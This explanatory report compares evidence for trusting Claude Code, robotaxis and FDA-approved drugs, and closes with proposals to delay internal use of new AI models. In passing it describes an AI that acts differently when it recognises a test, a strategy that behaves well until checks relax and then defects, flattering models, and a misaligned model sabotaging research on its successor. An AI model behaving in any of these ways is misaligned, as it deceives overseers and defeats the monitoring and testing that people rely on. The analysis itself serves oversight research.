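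Some evidence suggests that users' confidence in Claude Code had a basis. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But these people work for the developer, and the model improved over the same months. Across all users, the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, without jumps when a new model came out. If trust depended on each version's record, one might expect a drop after each release while people tested the new version. The smooth trend suggests that users carried their confidence over between versions, although an aggregate across a fast-growing group of users could hide a brief drop.

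### How carefully users check

Long experience with an AI is evidence that it is safe only if users would notice dangerous behavior. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they pay attention when a decision seems to matter.

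In a controlled study, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, but they knew someone was evaluating them.

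If the agent proposes a dangerous command one time in 100, a reviewer who notices every such command has a 37% chance of seeing none in 100 requests, and a reviewer who notices 13.6% of them has an 87% chance. Seeing none in 100 requests therefore raises the odds that the agent never proposes such commands by a factor of 2.7 for the attentive reviewer, but only 1.15 for the careless one. The careless reviewer may learn more from visible damage, but only after the command has run.

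In auto mode, a separate model reviews each action and blocks those it considers dangerous. It stopped 89% of the same commands, and that rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, unless users had chosen another setting. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which gains when people use its agent more, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

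Users who approve commands by hand can catch faults that the developer has overlooked or has a reason to ignore. Users of auto mode rely on Anthropic for both the agent and the system that reviews its commands, so they need other evidence about whether to trust Anthropic. Since the default changed, a high rate of automatic approval is also even weaker evidence of how much users trust the agent.

### How costly checking leads to unsafe systems

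Users' decisions about checking also affect what developers supply. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as checking a partner less after seeing it behave well for a while. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition in a model of users and AI developers who interact repeatedly. Some users always adopt the AI without checking, some never adopt it, and others check it and stop using it if they find it unsafe. Developers choose whether to make it safe. Over time, people copy strategies that have done well for others.

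In the main example, a user gains 4 per round from safe AI and loses 0.8 from unsafe AI. A developer earns 4 from each user who adopts its AI, minus a cost of 0.5 if the AI is safe or a penalty of 0.1 if it is unsafe. A safe developer therefore makes 3.5 per user, while an unsafe one makes 3.9 from a user who never checks. A user who checks leaves after the first of ten rounds, which reduces the unsafe developer's average to 0.39. If everyone tries the AI, safety is more profitable when more than about 11% of users check, so a small minority of careful users is enough to protect the rest.

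Everyone benefits when a careful user checks an AI, but only that user bears the burden of checking. While developers are behaving well, users who never check do best, so others copy them. Once too few people check, developers can profit by cutting safety. Bashir and colleagues found three lasting outcomes. Which of them are possible depends on the penalty and on whether unsafe AI still leaves users better off than having no AI.

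| | Unsafe AI harms users overall | Unsafe AI still benefits users overall |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty below the cost of safety | Unsafe AI that nobody adopts | Unsafe AI that nearly everyone adopts |
| Penalty above the cost of safety | Safe AI that nearly everyone adopts, or unsafe AI that nobody adopts | Safe AI that nearly everyone adopts |

The cost of checking affects which outcome the market moves towards, and how fast. In Bashir and colleagues' simulation of the main example, low-cost checks soon led developers to make all their AI safe, although the penalty was well below the cost of safety. When a check cost 0.5, an eighth of what safe AI is worth to a user, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe AI, and most users then stopped using AI.

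Users in this model don't discount the future, but impatience could move a market from one column of the table to the other. Suppose the loss of 0.8 consists of a benefit of 4 now and a harm of 4.8 a year later. To a user with a monthly δ of 0.9, that harm counts for only about 1.4 today, so unsafe AI seems worth 2.6. If the penalty is low, patient users would abandon the product, while impatient ones would keep using it and suffer the harm later. A flattering model might also stay in use for this reason, since its users enjoy the conversation immediately and may never connect a broken friendship with its advice.

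Checking is probably less effective in practice than in the model, where users always recognise unsafe AI when they look. If they noticed it only 13.6% of the time, like the testers in Anthropic's study, they would need about seven checks on average to find what one check finds in the model. Unsafe developers in the model are also penalised whether or not any user has caught them.

Bashir and colleagues also leave out developers or systems that behave well at first and change later. Perret and colleagues' more general model includes such a strategy, which cooperates until its partner has seen enough good behaviour to relax its checks, and then defects every time. If the partner still checks one round in four at random, the defector gets away with three bad rounds on average before being caught. If the partner has stopped checking altogether, the defector can continue for as long as the relationship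 lasts.

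## Robotaxis: Waymo, Cruise and Tesla

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has carried the public in driverless cars since 2020. No other AI application has such a long public record of real use. Waymo's worst failures are also hard to overlook, because a crash leaves damage, and US companies that run driverless cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

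### The miles needed to judge deaths

About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/1.09 × 100 million) without a death to give 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

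Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, but criticizes such estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

Testing how well a robotaxi avoids more common events takes fewer miles. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, roughly 350 times the national death rate, so 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that a robotaxi matches them. But a car can be good at avoiding common crashes and still have a rare, deadly fault.

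### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published figures. The intervals are approximate and do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

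| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These gaps are too large to be chance, so the main doubt is whether the comparison is fair. Waymo takes the human rates from police reports in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, human drivers would have had about 700 injury crashes, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%.

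Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends on the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear crashes, where the Waymo car is usually the one in front, Waymo had 88 where human drivers would have had 169.

Waymo did this analysis itself from public crash reports, and its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that one of these papers covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles.

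Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, checked this more independently for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. They read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars between 2021 and 2024, and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). They still relied on Waymo for the number of miles.

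Some of their results are based on too few crashes to be conclusive. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, which put its rate 19% above the human rate, but the uncertainty interval ran from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. Waymo's own data, which now cover five times as many miles, show 86% fewer cyclist injuries than the human benchmark.

Empty cars account for part of the reduction in injuries. About half the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so the airbag figures provide a check, and they show much the same reduction.

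### Whether the record reaches 275 million miles

Waymo has almost certainly driven 275 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported 220 million up to the end of March, and the fleet was adding about 51 million a quarter. At that rate, it would have passed that total in early July.

But the RAND calculation assumes that nobody died. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not to blame, but the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes that a driver did nothing to cause. With one death, the distance needed rises to 435 million miles. If all three crashes in the table's last row killed someone, it rises to at least 711 million. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to judge its death rate, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

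The answer also depends on the human benchmark. The 1.09 figure is a national average that includes freeways and country roads. In Teoh and colleagues' data for ordinary roads in Waymo's cities, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. A crash between two cars counts twice. On that measure, Waymo would need 136 million miles with no fatal crash, 215 million with one, or 352 million with three. Its record is therefore long enough on the local benchmark if it has had only one fatal crash, but not on the national one.

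### Failures that a good average can hide

Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused a crash. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. The Austin school district had counted about 20 cases, some of them after Waymo had updated the software to prevent this. No child was injured in these cases, so they don't appear in the injury figures. Waymo had also recalled about 1,200 cars in May 2025 because their software had let some of them hit gates and chains at low speed. In 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board began investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

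On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame six days earlier, and that another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction. Waymo had made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. After the November order, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

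Waymo says these recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. They don't contradict its good record, which is based on comparing crashes on surface streets. The company began offering freeway rides in California only in November 2025 and says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. A regulator can therefore learn little from the 271 million miles about how the cars handle a closed lane at freeway speed.

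A careless human driver endangers the people nearby, but a software fault can affect thousands of cars at once. Waymo can correct such a fault everywhere with one update, but the first update may not work, as happened with school buses and construction zones.

### Whether old miles count for new software

Waymo pools crashes from all its software versions. It argues that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse, and that safety researchers often pool data on several manufacturers' emergency braking systems for the same reason. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw definite conclusions from the figures.

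How much this matters depends on how common the event is. If a version stays in use for two months, the fleet drives about 34 million miles with it. Human drivers would have about 130 injury crashes over that distance, including about seven that caused serious injury or death. That is enough to judge the version by its own injury crashes. But at the national rate, human drivers would cause only 0.4 deaths, which is too few to judge the version by deaths. To pass RAND's test with a single version, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for about 16 months while the fleet drove 275 million miles. The fleet is large enough to gather this evidence in months rather than decades, but as with language models, the system may change before the evidence is complete.

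Pooled figures offer some evidence that updates haven't made the cars worse. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes at both 170 million and 271 million miles, so the reduction over the most recent 100 million miles must have been between about 81% and 83%, if the human benchmark stayed much the same. That supports carrying some confidence over to the next version. But the average could still hide a brief lapse, since a version that doubled the injury rate for two weeks would add only about five crashes to the 183.

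In a mailing-list post in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher defends calculations that assume nothing changes, on the grounds that they show the best case. If there are too few miles to support a claim of safety even under that assumption, the claim is certainly too strong. The researcher and colleagues prefer to ask how much driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had from their precautions. Waymo does something similar when it assesses each version against its own criteria before release and later uses crash data to check whether this process works. For deaths, though, that check comes long after the version is no longer in use, and outsiders must rely mainly on Waymo's own assessment.

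### Cruise's expansion and collapse

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016. In 2021, the companies said Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade, and in 2023 they were still aiming for $1 billion in 2025. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. It then expanded to Phoenix and Austin and prepared to enter more cities, including Houston, Dallas and Miami.

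On 10 August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet in the city.

On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. It had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

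Cruise met officials the next day to show them its video of the crash. The DMV later said Cruise had shown it only the part before the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. The chief executive resigned in November, and the company later laid off nearly 25% of its staff, as NBC Bay Area reported.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its report, published in January 2024, found that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video, but that poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging. The staff did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The investigators blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive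 them.

Quinn Emanuel described haste mainly in Cruise's response to the crash. Executives were so anxious to correct reports that their car had caused the first collision that the company kept giving the press an account that left out the dragging. The report is strong evidence that Cruise lacked candour, especially because Cruise paid for the investigation, but much weaker evidence that revenue targets had made the company expand too fast.

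On 10 December 2024, GM stopped funding its robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. By then GM had spent more than $10 billion on it.

Impatience alone can't explain why Cruise failed and Waymo survived. GM paid for Cruise for eight years, and a company that expects to earn $50 billion a year has a strong reason to protect its reputation. The two companies also differed in technology and leadership, and Cruise had bad luck, because a car driven by a human knocked the pedestrian into the path of Cruise's car. Crash data can't establish how well Cruise's cars drove either. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars, 38 of them in 2023, of the kind a person might report to the police. They couldn't calculate a comparable crash rate because only Waymo had published the necessary mileage.

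### Tesla's service

Tesla started supervised robotaxi rides in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* puts the fleet at more than 1,300 cars in December 2026, mostly in Texas and Florida, where the rules are looser. The fleet includes the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals.

Some of the fleet now drives without a safety monitor in the car. In July 2026, Tesla reported 380,000 such miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By 3 September, the total had passed one million (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles but did not make clear whether these included supervised rides or tests before the service opened.

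The July claim was weak evidence even if "notable" meant any crash with an injury. Waymo's human benchmark for Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have a 29% chance of covering 380,000 miles without an injury crash.

The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened in driverless service at about 5 miles an hour or less, while the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board. The total therefore combines two very different kinds of driving, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing the miles driven in each.

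NHTSA said in September that it was evaluating the Cybercab's introduction (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). In October it began reviewing whether to grant a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists three videos as evidence and no crashes or injuries. Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Tesla, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles driven, but any such calculation depends on the same unclear mileage.

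Waymo publishes its driverless miles for each city and identifies each crash it counts, so outsiders can repeat its calculations. No national rule requires this. Tesla's 10 million miles cannot be compared with Waymo's 271 million until Tesla explains what its figure includes. Even if all 10 million miles were unsupervised and involved no deaths, they would be less than 4% of the distance in RAND's calculation.

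### Expanding in stages

A company can't drive 275 million miles without a large fleet on public roads, so it has to start deploying before it has the evidence those miles would provide. Waymo expanded in stages. Its driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, and it added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. In its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind drivers normally report to the police.

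Deploying a new system on a small scale first limits the harm if it is unsafe in every respect. Suppose it has every kind of crash ten times as often as human drivers. In one million miles it would have about 38 injury crashes, enough for its operator to soon notice the problem, and the expected number of deaths would be 0.11. Over 51 million miles, which Waymo now drives in a quarter, the expected number of deaths would be 5.6.

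The same stage is unlikely to reveal a rare fault. A fault that kills one person every 20 million miles on average has only a 5% chance of killing anyone in the first million miles. At Waymo's present annual mileage, that fault would kill about ten people a year.

Stages also help only if earlier results carry over to later ones. Waymo's have carried over fairly well so far, with injury crash rates ranging from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. But none of its five cities gets much snow, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations. Freeways were also a new stage, and years of testing on them did not prevent the trouble with construction zones.

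When a stage goes badly, a regulator can reverse it without closing the whole service. California's order left Waymo free to continue on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. The DMV could act on incidents that had hurt nobody partly because the order harmed Waymo much less than the suspension had harmed Cruise.

If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, slower expansion means more injuries. When its fleet drove 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. It also cites a RAND study which found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument applies only if the cars are already at least slightly safer, and a company carrying its first passengers has driven too few miles to know whether they are.

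## Medicines approved under deadlines and on early results

Most of the evidence that AI companies cut testing short comes from people who worked on the tests. They can say that they had only days, but not whether the hurried models turned out worse. Medicine has better data on whether hurried reviews lead to worse results, because regulators record when they approve each drug and what they later learn about its safety. Researchers can use these records to compare hundreds of drugs over decades.

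### Approvals just before a deadline

Under a 1992 law, companies that apply to sell a new drug in the United States pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return, the FDA aims to review nine in ten applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, which treat serious conditions or improve on existing treatments. For other drugs, it was 12 months until 1997, when it fell to 10.

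*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains why such deadlines might lead to worse decisions. Everyone can see when the FDA misses a deadline, and the agency could then soon lose tens of millions of dollars that pay its staff. The damage from a poor decision is uncertain and takes years to appear. The agency may therefore act as if it cared only about the short term, even if its staff care a great deal about its long-term reputation.

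The deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month its chances had fallen by a factor of almost twelve. Approvals of other drugs bunched in the twelfth month and, after the deadline changed, in the tenth, so the deadline almost certainly caused the bunching.

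It is harder to show that the bunched decisions were worse. In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA then pointed out mistakes in their data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" itself.

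In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. The correction reduces the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a problem in the two groups, from about 5.3 to about 3.4. Only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second had a problem, so the 95% interval for the odds ratio is wide, from roughly 1.5 to 8.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and compared those approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. The intervals below are calculated from its standard errors.

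| Later event | Odds ratio for approval just before a deadline | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| End of sales of one dosage form | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Drugs approved just before a deadline also had about 70% more safety alerts. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and priority, and the company's experience, but drugs whose reviews run almost to the deadline may still be riskier in ways these measures miss. The researchers suspect that the harm comes from the last stage of a review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and may consult outside experts. In 2003, some FDA staff told government inspectors that they had to rush the labels. The evidence about outside experts is weaker. Drugs approved just before a deadline were less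 likely to go to an advisory committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

A team of FDA officials later examined more than 200 drugs and did not find the effect (Mezher 2017, *FDA Officials*). Eleven of the drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 received new black-box warnings, but how close a drug's approval came to the deadline predicted neither outcome. Eleven withdrawals are too few to rule out a large effect, but 30 warnings should probably have been enough to reveal a threefold difference if the officials measured closeness in a similar way.

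The evidence of bunching therefore still holds after the dispute, as does a roughly threefold difference in serious safety problems in Carpenter's own data. The original figures of 14% and 3% do not hold, and the figure of 6.92 for withdrawals is too imprecise to rely on. It remains unclear whether haste caused the difference. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, calls the finding "a potential link".

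### Deadlines that nobody set

Regulators also seem to hurry when no rule requires it. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that 18.6% of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States, but not in the Asian countries, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries, but not in the United States. The researchers think regulators are trying to finish pending work before holidays and the end of the year.

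Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. Drugs taken by more people attract more reports, so the researchers adjusted for how widely each drug was used, and the result held in the US data.

They also checked whether companies were timing their riskiest applications for a busy December. US drugs due for a decision in December had no more adverse effects than others, which counts against that explanation. But this also raises a doubt about the main result, because if hasty December reviews cause harm, some of it should appear among the drugs due that month, unless the FDA decided on most of them in other months.

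### Why companies avoid long trials

Time pressure can also affect which products companies test. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studied this in cancer, where a trial usually has to show that patients live longer. A private company funded a trial for advanced prostate cancer that took three years. The US government's National Cancer Institute funded a trial for prostate cancer that had not spread, which took 18 years because most of the patients lived for a long time.

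A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before trials begin. If the trial starts right after filing, a three-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial leaves two. Even a perfectly patient company therefore has reason to prefer the shorter trial. An impatient company has a further reason, because it gives too little weight to sales that start 18 years away.

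Budish and colleagues separate these two effects in a model. They compare the years of protected sales, weighted by how much the company values them today, with all the years in which the drug would be useful, weighted as society values them. The table applies their formulas to the two trial lengths, assuming that each year is worth 0.95 times the year before to society and 0.9025 times (0.95 × 0.95) to an impatient company. The table leaves out the partial patent extensions that US law allows for time spent in trials.

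| Company and patent | Share that counts for the company, 3-year trial | Share, 18-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, 20 years from invention | 58% | 10% |
| Impatient, patent never expires | 44% | 20% |
| Impatient, 20 years from invention | 36% | 4% |
| Impatient, 20 years from approval | 38% | 18% |

A patient company with a patent that never expired would count 100% in both cases. Starting the patent at approval would also remove a patient company's bias against long trials, since the share would be 64% for either length. An impatient company would still have a large bias, as the last row shows.

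The trial records fit the model. Between 1973 and 2011, almost 12,000 trials were for patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10% of whom survive five years. About 6,000 were for patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survive that long, and only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. This pattern changes little after adjusting for the years of life lost to each stage of cancer.

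Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers received less research because trials took longer or because scientists had fewer good ideas for treating them. They looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA has accepted blood-cell counts and similar results in place of survival. Such a substitute, called a surrogate endpoint, makes a trial short even if patients live for many years. Among these cancers, longer survival was not associated with less research, which suggests that long trials discouraged companies from researching other cancers.

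They then compared public and private funding, because any sensible funder prefers quicker results to some extent. Both supported fewer trials where patients lived longer, but the number fell significantly more steeply for private funders. All six drugs approved to prevent cancer had relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

The data do not show whether impatience or patents matter more, because public funders don't depend on patents and may also be more patient.

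### Cancer drugs approved on early measures

A surrogate endpoint can mislead. Levels of a protein called PSA tend to be higher in men with more extensive prostate cancer, but PSA doesn't drive the cancer, so a drug could lower it without helping anyone live longer. The thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o had a similar fault, because users could like an answer that didn't help them.

Under its accelerated approval programme, which began in 1992, the FDA accepts this risk for serious diseases. A company can start selling a drug once an early measure indicates that a benefit is reasonably likely, but must then run further trials to confirm it. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (2025) followed 167 cancer uses approved this way between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 61% had gained full approval, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 19%, and 20% still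 had only accelerated approval. The median time was 3.1 years to full approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

Among the uses with a final decision, 77% gained full approval, but the rest will probably do worse. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) found that the most beneficial drugs tended to complete their confirmatory trials soonest, and it advises patients and doctors to treat a delay as a warning. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) found one US drug that took 17.6 years to gain full approval after a first trial without a comparison group.

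Full approval also doesn't always mean that patients live longer. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025) examined 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020. Confirmatory trials had verified a benefit for 51 of them, but only 27 had evidence of longer survival. Another 30 had no such evidence, and the effect on survival was unknown for the remaining 33.

Safety problems also take time to emerge. Of 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020, 69% later had a safety action by the FDA, usually a new warning, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026). The median time to the first action was 2.2 years. These figures don't show that faster approval caused the problems, because they include no comparison with ordinary approvals, but they suggest how long such problems can go unnoticed.

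### What patients gain from speed

People with advanced cancer often can't wait three years for a confirmatory trial. If full approval counts as proof of benefit, 102 of the cancer uses in the larger study succeeded and 31 failed. Assuming similar numbers of patients for each use, early access then does more good than harm as long as the harm from a failed drug is less than about 3.3 times the benefit of a successful one. If only longer survival counts, the smaller study had 27 successes and 30 failures, which lowers that limit to 0.9. The case for speed therefore depends heavily on whether a benefit such as slower tumour growth is worth having even if patients don't live longer.

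Early measures can also lead companies to develop drugs they would otherwise never have tested. Budish and colleagues estimate that US patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long delays before drugs reach the market. They base this estimate on cancers with accepted surrogate endpoints and assume that equally good endpoints could exist for other cancers.

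The same defence may apply to approvals made under deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall. Cohen and colleagues estimate that hurried December reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they couldn't measure how many people the same drugs helped. If regulators are usually too cautious, quicker reviews could be an improvement, but that would be a reason to relax the standard all year rather than only before the holidays.

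### From medicines to AI models

FDA reviewers earn nothing from a drug's sales, yet deadlines affected the timing of their decisions. An AI developer loses sales whenever it delays a launch, so it has at least as much reason to finish its tests on time. It can also move its own deadline, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Nobody is likely to measure the effect for AI soon. The corrected 2008 comparison used 314 drugs, and researchers still dispute its result. The earlier table of outside testing times covers only 14 model releases in three and a half years, and it doesn't show which releases developers rushed to meet a planned date.

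The preference for quick measures probably carries over to AI more directly. For a developer, a model being replaced by its successor is much like a drug's patent expiring. If a model will be on sale for a year, a year-long study of how its advice affects users' relationships will end too late to help sell it, however patient the developer is. The bias should be much weaker for common faults, because a developer can collect a million conversations in days, while a drug company has to wait to see how long patients live.

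A drug company also has legal duties that have no close equivalent for most AI releases. It can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, and accelerated approval requires it to keep testing the drug afterward. The further testing is useful because the drug stays the same. If a developer replaced its model every six months, it would have done so six times before a 3.1-year confirmatory study of the first version ended.

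Controlled trials are easier to run for software than for drugs, because assigning users to a new version is quicker and cheaper than recruiting patients. But OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o mainly measured what users liked, whereas a confirmatory drug trial must test whether the drug benefits patients.

A drug can't recognise a trial and work better because of it. If an early measure misleads doctors, it is because the measure is only weakly connected to patients' health, which a longer trial can reveal. A longer trial may reveal nothing more about an AI that recognises tests, because the AI could behave better for as long as the trial lasts.

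## Proposals for a fixed waiting period before a new model is used

Several proposals from late 2026 would set a minimum time between training an AI model and using it, whereas the FDA's deadlines limit how long a review should take. Most of the proposals concern use inside the developer's own company, which can begin long before customers have access to a model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that internal use can carry serious risks of misuse or misalignment, and that thieves might steal a powerful model even if nobody is using it.

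The newer proposals mostly target one internal use, AI research. A misaligned model that helps build its successor might sabotage the work or train the successor to share its goals.

### What each proposal blocks

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines legislation that includes a waiting period. A developer couldn't use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend this period substantially. The aim is to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei says AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon. The restriction covers only this use, so it wouldn't by itself delay sales to customers.

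Anthropic is trying a shorter waiting period for its own models. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, safety and security work is exempt, and Amodei describes Anthropic's steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Earlier in November, annawang (2026) proposed a broader rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A developer would have to file each checkpoint's hash with an auditor and then wait a set number of days before using the checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the auditor can tell whether the developer has since changed them. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems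 that short tests tend to miss, such as those arising from memory, long tasks or large groups of agents.

The developer could keep training the checkpoint during the wait. annawang considered blocking this too, but thought developers would then set aside fewer checkpoints for testing. The auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific emergency.

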